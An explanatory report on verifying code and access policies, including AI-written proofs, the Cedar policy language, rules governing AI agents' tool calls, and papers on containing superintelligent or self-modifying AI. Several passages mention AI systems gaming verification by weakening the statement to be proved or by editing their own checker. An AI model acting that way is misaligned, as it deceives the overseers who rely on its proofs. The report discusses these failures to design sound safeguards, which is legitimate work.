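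Many conditions that one solver fails to solve can be solved by another, or by the same solver with more time. Dančo and colleagues' solver solved about five times as many of the number-theoretic problems as Z3. In Lipparini and colleagues' tests, raising the limit from 24 to 300 seconds increased the number of problems Z3 solved from 17,225 to 19,644.

Other failures involve decidable arithmetic. Whether x(x + 1) is even depends only on whether x is even, so checking the two cases is enough. The VeRAPAk project had trouble with products of real numbers, for which Tarski's algorithm always finds an answer, although it can take far too long.

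Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, looked for the causes of instability in 11 queries. Six were unstable because of bugs in Z3, two because of unsuitable settings, and three because users had misunderstood how triggers work. One query had only four 32-bit variables, so it was decidable, but its running time varied greatly with a number in an assertion that should not have mattered. Changing one setting made Z3 finish at once. The study suggests that engineers can fix much of today's instability. How much is unclear, because the researchers studied only 11 queries and did not choose them systematically. Each query also took several days to diagnose.

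## Can AI-written proofs take the place of a decision procedure?

When a solver times out on a condition, it has failed to find a proof, but the author of the code may already have one. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, and a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. This check always finishes, so it is decidable whether a given text proves a given statement, even if the statement is about products of unbounded integers. A company can therefore require whoever writes the code, whether a person or an AI system, to deliver it with a certificate, which is a proof or a solution that a simple program can check.

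The certificate is a proof if the code is safe and an input that breaks the requirement if the code is unsafe. Running the code on that input confirms the violation.

Checking a proof is usually fast, but a step such as "try all values up to 10¹⁵" takes one line to write and a long time to check. Proofs can also be extremely long, and no algorithm can choose a large enough limit on their length for every statement. This was the obstacle in Rosko's work on cubic equations.

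### Proof-carrying code

The idea of delivering code together with a proof comes from research on operating systems. The central part of an operating system, the kernel, sometimes has to run code from a source it has no reason to trust. It can check each memory access while the code runs, but this slows the code down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a different arrangement:

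1. The kernel publishes its safety rules, for example which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The author sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rules.
3. The kernel works out from the program it has received what the proof has to establish, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.
4. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the program at full speed.

Step 3 protects the kernel even if somebody alters the program in transit. Either the proof no longer matches the program and the kernel rejects it, or the proof still matches and the altered program is safe too. This protection doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the kernel therefore needs neither cryptography nor advice from a third party.

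An AI system can be the untrusted author. Language models sometimes make up steps that sound right, which is a serious fault in an explanation but does little harm in a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits these models because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### Two certificates

Consider this function in Python:

```
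def check(x, y):
    assert x*x - 3*y*y != 2
```

A search through all pairs of integers never finds a failure and never stops, but the number 3 is enough to prove the function safe. If x² − 3y² = 2, then x² = 3y² + 2, so x² leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. No square does this, because every square leaves the same remainder as 0², 1² or 2², which leave 0, 1 and 1. A checker given the number 3 only has to try the nine pairs of remainders for x and y.

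This certificate doesn't cover the same function in Java, because wrapping at 2³² changes remainders on division by 3. Remainders on division by 8 work for both languages, since 2³² is a multiple of 8. If x and y are both odd, their squares leave remainder 1, so x² − 3y² leaves the same remainder as 1 − 3 = −2, which is 6. If both are even, x² − 3y² is a multiple of 4, and if only one is even, it is odd, so the remainder is never 2.

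For the purchasing rule, remainders are no help because the condition consists of inequalities. Its certificate is the earlier proof, rewritten as an identity:

1001 − u − p = (u − 1)(p − 1) + (1000 − u·p)

A checker can confirm it by multiplying out the brackets. Both parts on the right are at least 0 for every permitted order, so u + p is at most 1001. In Lean, the statement and its proof take three lines:

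```
theorem rule_is_safe (u p : ℤ) (hu : 1 ≤ u) (hp : 1 ≤ p)
    (h : u * p ≤ 1000) : u + p ≤ 1001 := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.mpr hu) (sub_nonneg.mpr hp)]
```

The first two lines state the theorem, where ℤ means the integers. The last line gives Lean the fact (u − 1)(p − 1) ≥ 0, which Lean then combines with the assumptions.

Neither kind of certificate works for every safe function. A procedure for real numbers can find the identity above, but it can't prove the first function safe, because x² − 3y² = 2 has the real solution x = √2, y = 0. Remainders can't rule out integer solutions to some equations that have none, such as x²y + 2y + 1 = 0 from an earlier section, because these equations have solutions modulo every positive integer. Proof assistants are more flexible because they accept any argument that follows from their axioms.

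### AI-written proofs about existing software

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how long a proof can be for a short piece of code. It says that this assertion never fails for integers:

```
def check(a, b, c, n):
    assert min(a, b, c) < 1 or n < 3 or a**n + b**n != c**n
```

Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The computer-checked proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude could build on mathematics that people had already worked out, so the result is evidence of AI's ability to write formal proofs more than of its ability to discover proofs.

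Ordinary software rarely needs such deep mathematics, but it has far more details. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a way of turning tests into proofs. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library already had small test programs that pass it an input and should end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing can confirm this only for the inputs it tries, while a proof covers all inputs within its stated limits.

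Using existing tests also meant that nobody had to decide separately for each library what to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote the proofs for 239 test programs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks. The total length given in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) works out to about 750,000 lines per test program. No person could read that much, but nobody needs to if the checker is reliable.

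The guarantees hold only for inputs under 64 MB, for a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, and for a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most computers use other processors, so most people run different compiled files from the ones the proofs cover. Where Claude found and repaired bugs, the proof applies to the repaired version. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe. Even a library that never crashes can calculate the wrong result.

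The limits on input and memory also put these questions in a decidable class, so the proofs are not examples of AI overcoming the limit set by the MRDP theorem. They do succeed where exhaustive checking is infeasible, since there are more than 2 to the power 500 million possible inputs.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the absence of crashes by proving security properties of the main software library behind the messaging app Signal. One such property is that an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust because they describe the processor and state what the code must do. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the agents that wrote the proofs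 could not change the specifications.

For comparison, *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that experts took years to write the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. That proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification says, which is much more than the absence of crashes, so the two efforts are not directly comparable. Still, writing proofs clearly takes much less effort than it used to.

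### Benchmark results

Benchmarks give a more systematic measure than selected projects, though most published scores come from older models. The simplest task is to complete the proof of an existing program. In DafnyBench, the model has to supply the invariants and other proof hints for 782 Dafny programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later, both with Claude models, and that 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models tested.

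Better tools around a model also help. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) raised the score of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 70% to 86% on the same benchmark. The system removes unnecessary invariants, suggests general proof strategies and rejects any answer that changes the program instead of proving it.

Vericoding is harder because the model receives only a formal specification and has to write both the program and its proof. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on thousands of such tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on the 62 tasks about big numbers, and each retry included the error messages from the previous attempt.

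| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| All tasks, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Big numbers, best single model | 26% | 3% | 13% |
| Big numbers, at least one of nine models | 48% | 5% | 13% |

Part of the gap between Dafny and Verus comes from how they handle integers. Dafny programs can use mathematical integers throughout, while Verus programs calculate with Rust's fixed-width integers, so the proof also has to rule out overflow. The low Lean scores probably have other causes. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics, and that they received the proof state only five times, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

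None of these benchmarks measures nonlinear arithmetic separately. The big-number tasks come closest, since they are algorithms from cryptography for numbers too large for one machine word. One task is to add two numbers given as lists of binary digits and prove that the value of the result is the sum of the two values. The program has only a few lines, but the proof has to account for the carry through a list of any length. The models did much worse on the big-number tasks than on the others, even with twice as many attempts. But there are only 62 of these tasks, so a 5% success rate means three solved tasks, and some of the Verus versions differ from the Dafny originals because a language model translated them.

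The models in the table are now more than a year old, so these percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* describes a more recent case, in which Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 helped to verify the notoriously intricate Hopcroft–Tarjan algorithm, which tests whether a network stays connected when any two of its points are removed. People still made the decisions that mattered for correctness and stepped in when the models got stuck. *AutoSpec* (2026) also notes that existing benchmarks don't systematically test agents on real programs that a tool has translated into a verification language.

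### Safe code without a proof

A company that accepts code only with a proof will reject some safe code, however capable the AI system is, because every sound verifier misses some safe functions, even one that tries all possible certificates. But a decision procedure has to handle every program it is given, whereas someone writing new code can try another version if they can't prove the first one safe. In tests by Bursuc and colleagues, a model may change its program between attempts to make the proof easier.

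Many requirements become very easy to prove if the program tests them directly. The purchasing software could calculate u + p for each order and deny the order if the sum exceeds 1001. The requirement then follows from the test, and the proof no longer involves the product. This works for any requirement that the program can test on a single request. The extra test may deny requests the company wanted to permit, although in this example it denies none. The method doesn't work when the program has no safe action to take if the test fails, as in software that controls an aircraft.

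An author's failure to deliver a proof is not evidence that the code is dangerous. All 782 programs in DafnyBench have a known proof, so the 11% on which the best model failed were just as safe as the others. A company can search for a proof and for a violation at the same time, but both searches may run forever, so it needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when the limit expires, and the sound rule is to reject the code.

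### Proofs of the wrong statement

A checked proof guarantees only the statement it proves. The purchasing rule's requirement is that u + p be at most 1001 for every permitted order. A program that denies every order meets this requirement, and its proof is trivial. To exclude such a program, the specification also has to state which orders the program must permit.

Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The models gave trivial solutions to some of these tasks, which was correct given what they had been asked. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a 2026 thesis, therefore retested newer models on only 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks, leaving out, among others, those whose specifications a language model had derived from informal Python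 code or from documentation.

A specification can also be true only because its assumptions can never all hold. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 · 5 = 45. One tool translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an assumption that is never true, so the false step became provable. A simple safeguard is to require an example that satisfies all the assumptions. One unit at one dollar is such an example for the purchasing rule, but the mistranslated step has none.

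Lean can't detect such errors, because the translated statement is well formed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which Lean could read 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another study, language models wrote specifications for Verus, and other models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults.

The statement may also describe a different program from the one that runs. The Lean theorem above is about mathematical integers, so it remains true even if the company's software is in Java, where the rule still permits 65,536 units at 65,536 dollars each. An AI system that reads a program and writes a model of it in Lean can make this mistake without any proof failing. Tolmach and Klaus describe tests in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing distributed systems. Nearly all the descriptions were grammatically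 correct, but they matched the code only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to describe one program, it largely reproduced the specification from the original paper on the method the program uses.

Such a description can still help find bugs. A fixed translator is safer for proving something about the program itself, because correcting one of its rules corrects the translation of every program that uses the rule. *AutoSpec* uses a fixed translator to turn Rust into Lean. The proofs about the 123 libraries and about Signal start from machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler or on a translation of the source code.

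An AI system that is rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Bursuc and colleagues blocked several ways of doing this, such as replacing a requirement with "true" or assuming something false, from which anything can be proved. Under the arrangement Necula and Lee proposed, the receiver of the code determines what has to be proved, so the system cannot replace a requirement with "true". If the same AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, someone else has to read the specification.

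### Trust in the checker

Proof assistants keep the part that must be correct as small as possible. In Lean and Rocq, this part is the kernel, a program that checks every proof, whatever tool or model wrote it. An error in a proof-writing tool can lead to a proof that the kernel rejects, but an invalid proof can pass only if the kernel itself has an error.

Users can also tell a proof assistant to accept a statement without proof, using "sorry" in Lean and "admit" in others. This helps while a proof is unfinished, but it is easy to leave in place. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that this happened in a verified library for ML-KEM, an encryption standard. By this account, the library's formal specification calculated a different function from the one in the standard, and nobody noticed because the proof connecting the code to the specification had only been admitted. Symbolic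 Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's maker, so its account is not neutral. But anyone can check such a claim, because the project's files list the admitted parts.

The software around a verified program can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million test runs of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been verified in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a buffer overflow (a write beyond the memory reserved for the data) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proofs did not cover the runtime.

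## How do policy languages keep their checks decidable?

A company that demands a proof with every program can keep using an undecidable language, but someone has to write the proofs. The designer of a policy language can instead leave out the features that make checking undecidable. This works better for policies than for programs in general, because policies are usually short and organisations ask the same few questions about all of them.

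Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its open-source policy language Cedar to keep checks decidable, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar*. An application sends each request to Cedar, which returns "allow" or "deny". The request specifies who is acting, what they want to do and to which resource, and it can include other data such as amounts. Each rule begins with "permit" or "forbid". Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

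The purchasing rule looks like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when {
    context.units >= 1 && context.price >= 1 &&
    context.units * context.price <= 1000
};
```

### Questions about policies

A second policy can express the company's requirement that units and price add up to at most 1001 by permitting an order only when context.units + context.price <= 1001. The purchasing rule meets the requirement if the second policy permits every order that the rule permits. A violation is an order that the rule permits and the second policy denies, so checking the rule means determining whether such an order exists, which is a satisfiability question. Other common questions about policies also reduce to satisfiability.

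| Question about policies A and B | Condition for the solver |
|---|---|
| Does A ever permit anything? | A permits the request |
| Does A permit everything? | A denies the request |
| Does B permit everything that A permits? | A permits the request and B denies it |
| Do A and B permit the same requests? | exactly one of them permits the request |
| Do A and B ever permit the same request? | both permit the request |

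If the solver returns "sat", it also gives values that describe a concrete request, such as one that the new version of a policy permits and the old version denies. One can also compare a policy with and without a particular rule. If both versions permit the same requests, the rule has no effect.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application in which a single rule lets users view the photos they own, as well as any PNG or JPEG file that is not private. A developer splits it into three simpler rules. One permits owners to view their photos, another permits everyone to view PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbids viewing private files. Comparing the two versions shows that the new policy is less permissive. Forbid rules override permit rules, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. An ordinary test would reveal this only if someone thought to check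 whether owners can view their private photos.

### Which features make Cedar decidable

Cedar has no general loops, so each rule is a finite expression that a translator can turn into a formula. The translator gets the type of each value, such as number or string, from a schema that lists the kinds of users, resources and actions and the data that belong to each.

These features alone would not make the checks decidable, because Cedar can add, subtract and multiply integers, so a rule can test whether any polynomial D is zero. If the integers were unbounded, no algorithm could decide for every such rule whether it ever permits anything, as an earlier section showed. Cedar's arithmetic is decidable because its integer type, Long, has a fixed width of 64 bits. The translator represents each Long as a bit-vector.

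Fixed width mattered less in Cedar's original design because it allowed multiplication only by constants. That arithmetic is linear, so it would have remained decidable even with unbounded integers. Cedar's 2024 proposal *General multiplication in Cedar* removed the restriction because it confused users and had led to bugs. The developers argued that, with bit-vectors, multiplying two variables is usually not much harder to analyse than multiplying by a constant. They accepted that some products would be slow to analyse and preferred to warn users about these.

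The proposal also notes that general multiplication rules out unbounded integers as Cedar's default number type. The developers could still add them as a separate type with its own multiplication, but the questions in the table would then be undecidable for policies that use this type.

Strings and groups need other restrictions, because they can be of any size. For strings, Cedar offers equality and simple patterns such as "*.png". Groups are harder because a team can belong to another team, which can belong to a third, and no team may contain itself, even indirectly. Cutler and colleagues consider the condition that team A is in team B and team B is in team A. This can never be true, but a solver without any rules about teams would treat it as possible and raise a false alarm.

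Cedar's translator gives the solver the rule that a team is not inside itself, along with a similar rule about chains of teams. It states these rules only for the teams, users and other items that the policy can look up. Since a policy has no loops, it has finitely many expressions that look up these items, and the formula needs no quantifiers. Stating the rules for every team would require quantifiers, which make the formulas undecidable, and solvers then time out or return "unknown".

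The solver may still put impossible groups elsewhere in its answer. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a solution in which a course category called "All" contains itself, although the policy never looks at the groups above it. Another program, the extractor, repairs the answer by removing the parent groups of such items. This cannot change the decision, because the policy does not depend on those groups.

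### Proofs that the translation is correct

A mistake in the translation could make the verifier check something other than what the user asked. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the translation is sound and complete. Torlak's framework, SymCert, has Lean proofs for five complete analyses, including the step that turns a solver's answer back into a request.

Torlak derives the correctness of the translation from two simpler properties:

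- If all the data are already filled in, translating an expression gives the same result as evaluating it in Cedar.
- Filling in the data before the translation gives the same result as filling them in afterwards.

Together they imply that the formula agrees with Cedar on every valid input. This last step takes only four lines of Lean, but the proofs it relies on are much longer. SymCert has about 2,200 lines of definitions and 21,700 lines of proof, and the proofs took 505 hours to write. An earlier attempt in Dafny covered only part of the language in about 8,000 lines, which were hard to maintain.

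In Torlak's theorems, completeness means that every violation an analysis reports is real. If the solver also answers every query, the analysis recognises every safe policy as safe, as the definition used so far requires. The theorems assume that the solver is correct. AWS runs a Rust version of the analyses, so the proofs do not apply directly to the software in use, though AWS tests that software daily against the Lean version.

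Torlak measured median solving times below 40 milliseconds on eight example applications with 2 to 15 rules each. In three of the eight, the analyses found rules that other rules made redundant. These times are encouraging for ordinary access rules, but they don't establish how fast the solver would be on policies with many products.

### Overflow in the purchasing rule

When a calculation in a rule exceeds the range of a Long, Cedar produces an error and ignores the rule. According to Cedar's documentation, a permit rule may then fail to allow access, and a forbid rule may fail to block it.

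This behaviour is safe for the purchasing rule. An order of 4,294,967,296 units at 4,294,967,296 dollars each costs 2⁶⁴ dollars, which is too large for a Long. A Java program with 64-bit integers would calculate a cost of 0 and approve the order. Cedar ignores the rule and, because no other rule permits the order, denies it. Cedar calculates the product correctly for any order it permits, so the proof that u + p is at most 1001 applies.

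But suppose an AI system writes the same policy as two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { context.units >= 1 && context.price >= 1 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { context.units * context.price > 1000 };
```

The two versions agree whenever the product fits in a Long. But for the order above, Cedar ignores the forbid rule, still applies the permit rule, and approves a purchase of 18 quintillion dollars.

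Cedar also has a validator that checks a policy against the schema before use, but according to Cedar's documentation, it does not detect overflow. Comparing the two versions does detect it, because the translation represents every result as a value or an error. A rule applies only if its result is "true". When the product overflows, the forbid rule's result is an error, so the rule does not apply, and the solver can return this order as a request on which the versions differ. The presentation *Lean* also lists an analysis that checks whether a policy can ever produce an error.

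The repair suggested earlier for Java, testing the size of the inputs first, also works for the forbid rule:

```
when {
    context.units > 1000 || context.price > 1000 ||
    context.units * context.price > 1000
}
```

Cedar evaluates the parts from left to right and stops at the first true one, so it calculates the product only if both numbers are at most 1000. The permit rule already requires both to be at least 1. No order can now get past the limit by making the product overflow.

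### What the designer gives up

The limit on the size of a Long in Cedar does not affect the purchasing rule, since no permitted order comes near it. Other rules are harder or impossible to write. Cedar cannot add up the costs of a list of products, so the application has to calculate the total and include it in the request. Cedar's analysis then treats the total as an arbitrary number and cannot detect a mistake in the sum.

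Cedar has no division either. Policy writers can often work around this, for example by replacing "the average price is at most 40 dollars" with "the total is at most 40 times the number of units". Cedar can compare decimal numbers but not multiply them, so a price of 19.99 dollars has to be written as 1,999 cents before it can be multiplied. AWS's *Limitations* adds that Cedar has no floating-point numbers and no regular expressions, a more powerful kind of text pattern.

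### Rego and Zelkova

Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, is more expressive. Its rules can search through lists and nested data, and policy writers can define how rules combine. Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyser for Rego would be hard to build because Rego is based on Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts, and the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable.

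That result relies on rules that refer to themselves, which Open Policy Agent rejects. But Rego rules can express conditions such as "for every entry in the list, there is another entry that refers to it". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether some finite collection of data satisfies an arbitrary statement built from "for every" and "there is". So no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Rego policy ever permits a request, even if the policy contains no arithmetic. Cedar avoids this problem by not letting rules use "for every" and "there is" in this way.

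Open Policy Agent can still decide individual requests, because each contains a particular, finite collection of data, but greater expressiveness can make decisions slower. When Cutler and colleagues increased the number of users, groups, documents and folders from 5 of each to 50 of each in one test, the median decision time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds in Rego and from 4 to 5 microseconds in Cedar. Most of these researchers worked for AWS, and they wrote the Rego policies themselves.

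Zelkova is an AWS tool that analyses the rules controlling access to AWS cloud services. Torlak reports that it runs a billion times a day. The rule language is much simpler than Cedar. It has no nested expressions or groups of groups, and the main difficulty is text patterns. Zelkova translates the rules into formulas about bit-vectors, strings and regular expressions. The translation is sound but not complete, so even a simple language doesn't guarantee a complete analysis.

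### Checking a language model's answers

AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a language model's answers with a company's written rules. It became generally available in August 2025. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a company uploads a document such as its rules on parental leave, and language models turn it into logical rules and a list of variables. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into values for these variables, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them. The service reports the result but does not block the answer.

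AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists true-or-false values and whole numbers among the variable types. Typical rules are comparisons, such as a credit score of at least 700. AWS warns that the service may time out or return "TOO_COMPLEX" when rules involve nonlinear arithmetic. The service can also return this result when a policy has too many variables or its rules interact in complicated ways. "TOO_COMPLEX" works like a solver's "unknown", so the service is not guaranteed to answer every question a company can express.

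The purchasing rule multiplies two variables, so it could run into this limit. Making the total cost a separate variable would keep the rule linear, but the solver, like Lean's linear solver, could then no longer prove that units and price add up to at most 1001.

Translation is a separate source of error. A "VALID" result covers only what the variables record. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the service may return "VALID". AWS advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%, but this is a best case, and a company still has to test how often the service correctly translates the company's rules and users' questions.

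### Rules for AI agents

AI agents act through tools, for example to issue refunds or transfer money. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service generally available since March 2026, checks each tool call against Cedar rules before the call takes effect. A manipulated or mistaken agent cannot change the rules because they are outside the agent. The rules apply only to calls that pass through AWS's gateway.

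Administrators can describe the rules in English and have a language model write the Cedar code. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the service first checks that the code refers to real tools and inputs. It then uses Cedar's analysis to look for rules that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one example, a refund rule meant for gold or platinum customers requires a customer to be both, so it never permits anything. The service returns such errors to the language model to correct. AWS says this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figure.

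These checks cannot detect a plausible rule with the wrong meaning. If the administrator wants to permit refunds up to 500 dollars and the model writes 5,000, the rule is neither impossible nor unlimited, so it passes. The company could catch the mistake by stating a requirement, such as "no refund above 500 dollars", and checking the rule against it. As with specifications for proofs, someone else has to review this requirement.

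Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it cannot limit how much an agent transfers over several calls unless the application supplies the running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (August 2026) describes Dogwood, a new language whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. For example, a rule can add up all transfers in the past 12 hours and block the next one if it would bring the total above $50,000.

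Deciding one call in Dogwood is still straightforward, because the history so far is finite. Checking in advance what a policy permits is harder, because an agent's history can have any length. SymCert's theorems cover only single requests, so they do not establish that these advance checks are decidable for Dogwood.

A language model can also write Dogwood rules from a company's documents. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service sets aside requirements it cannot express in Dogwood. For example, it sets aside a requirement to deny wire transfers on weekends, because Dogwood cannot determine the day of the week. It also sets aside a requirement to act in the customer's best financial interest, because that doesn't state a condition on any particular action.

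For the rest, the service checks the syntax and the names of tools and inputs, and returns each rule next to the sentence it came from. AWS tells users to compare the two, because validation does not confirm that a rule means what they intended. If a document limits refunds to $2,500 but the refund tool counts in cents, a rule that compares the amount with 2500 passes validation and blocks every refund above $25.

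## Do undecidability results show that AI systems cannot be verified?

So far this report has covered how to check code and rules that AI systems write or have to obey. Some researchers have applied undecidability theorems to AI systems themselves and concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently capable one. Whether this follows depends on what they require of a verifier. The integer functions from earlier sections are a useful test case because they form an undecidable class but are simple enough to follow by hand.

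### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The paper calls the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. The strategy therefore has to solve the "harming problem" of deciding, for any R and D, whether the run will cause harm.

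The proof that the harming problem is undecidable uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I, which harms nobody because T has no connection to the outside world, and then performs a harmful action. It causes harm exactly when T stops on I, so an algorithm for the harming problem would also solve the halting problem.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that R can simulate every Turing machine and that D can include any input to such a machine. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They also reject restricting the program. In their view, formal verification suits narrow applications such as train scheduling, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a programming language that can express every algorithm and needs the state of the world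 as its input.

This definition of containment requires a verifier to be both sound and complete, since the strategy must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a strategy that also stops some harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case we have to accept a small but positive error rate, but the only errors a sound verifier makes are rejections of harmless programs.

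A supervisor can also control HaltHarm easily without predicting anything, by letting T run and blocking the harmful action if the program ever reaches it. This works in the proof because the harmful action is a single, known instruction. In practice, recognising a harmful action may be the hardest part.

### General and self-modifying AI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats an AI system as a Turing machine and safety as a non-trivial property of what it computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for all Turing machines. The paper distinguishes narrow AI, which can stay within the decidable theory of the real numbers, from general AI, which needs natural numbers with addition and multiplication.

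Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, though the search may take far too long. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds for all finite configurations. Similarly, an algorithm can decide whether a Diophantine equation has a solution within a given bound, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Diophantine equation has any solution at all. A company, however, runs its software on a particular machine. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a self-modifying system may move to another configuration. The company would then have to check the new configuration before allowing the move.

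The paper's main theorem concerns self-modification. An update rule turns each program into its next version, and the theorem makes three assumptions:

- what the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how its code is written;
- a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and its next version is also unsafe;
- the update makes at least one safe program unsafe.

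No algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether its status as safe or unsafe stays the same after the update. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that, even for a program already known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be safe. If that conclusion were true, only a system that had stopped changing its behaviour could have a lasting certificate. In the paper's own example, "safe" means that a program returns an answer for every input, and the update removes the answers for all inputs except 0. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm can always correctly answer "no". The undecidable part is whether the program was safe before the update.

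The conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose the current version always returns the number n, and the update replaces it with the function fₙ from earlier, which is safe exactly when program n does not stop on input n. Every current version is safe, but no algorithm can determine for every n whether the next version will be safe.

The builder of an AI system that updates itself can choose the update rule. For example, the rule could allow a new version only if it comes with a safety proof that a fixed checker accepts. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too, even if the system's behaviour never stops changing. The system must not be able to edit the checker, or it could make the checker accept anything.

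The paper also argues that using one AI system to supervise another doesn't help. A supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, and one that is strong enough is itself a general AI system that needs supervision. The claim about weaker supervisors assumes that they see the system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. This is true of testing, but a proof checker can use the code itself. For example, checking 16 pairs of remainders was enough to show that none of the infinitely many pairs of integers solves x² + y² = 3. A small, fixed checker can therefore certify the work of a much more capable system, with no need for a further AI supervisor.

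### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider AI systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if some group of people assumes it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

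For a given system, one can construct a program G whose input consists of a program P and a record of the system's run on P. G checks that the record is genuine and that it ends with the verdict that P stops on every input. If both are true, G runs P on G's own input and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove that G always stops, because G runs P only when P is certain to stop. But the system itself can never certify that G always stops. If it did, we could run G on its own code and the record of that verdict, and G would have to return a result different from the one it returns, which is impossible.

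Their advantage comes entirely from assuming that the system is accurate. Similarly, anyone who assumes that a verifier V is sound can conclude that fₘ, the function built from V's own code, is safe, but the proof fails if the assumption is wrong. Designers could add the assumption to the system as an axiom, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the new system would have its own version of G. They also note that the result is about worst cases, and that a system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. By their definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it misses even one program that a human can solve.

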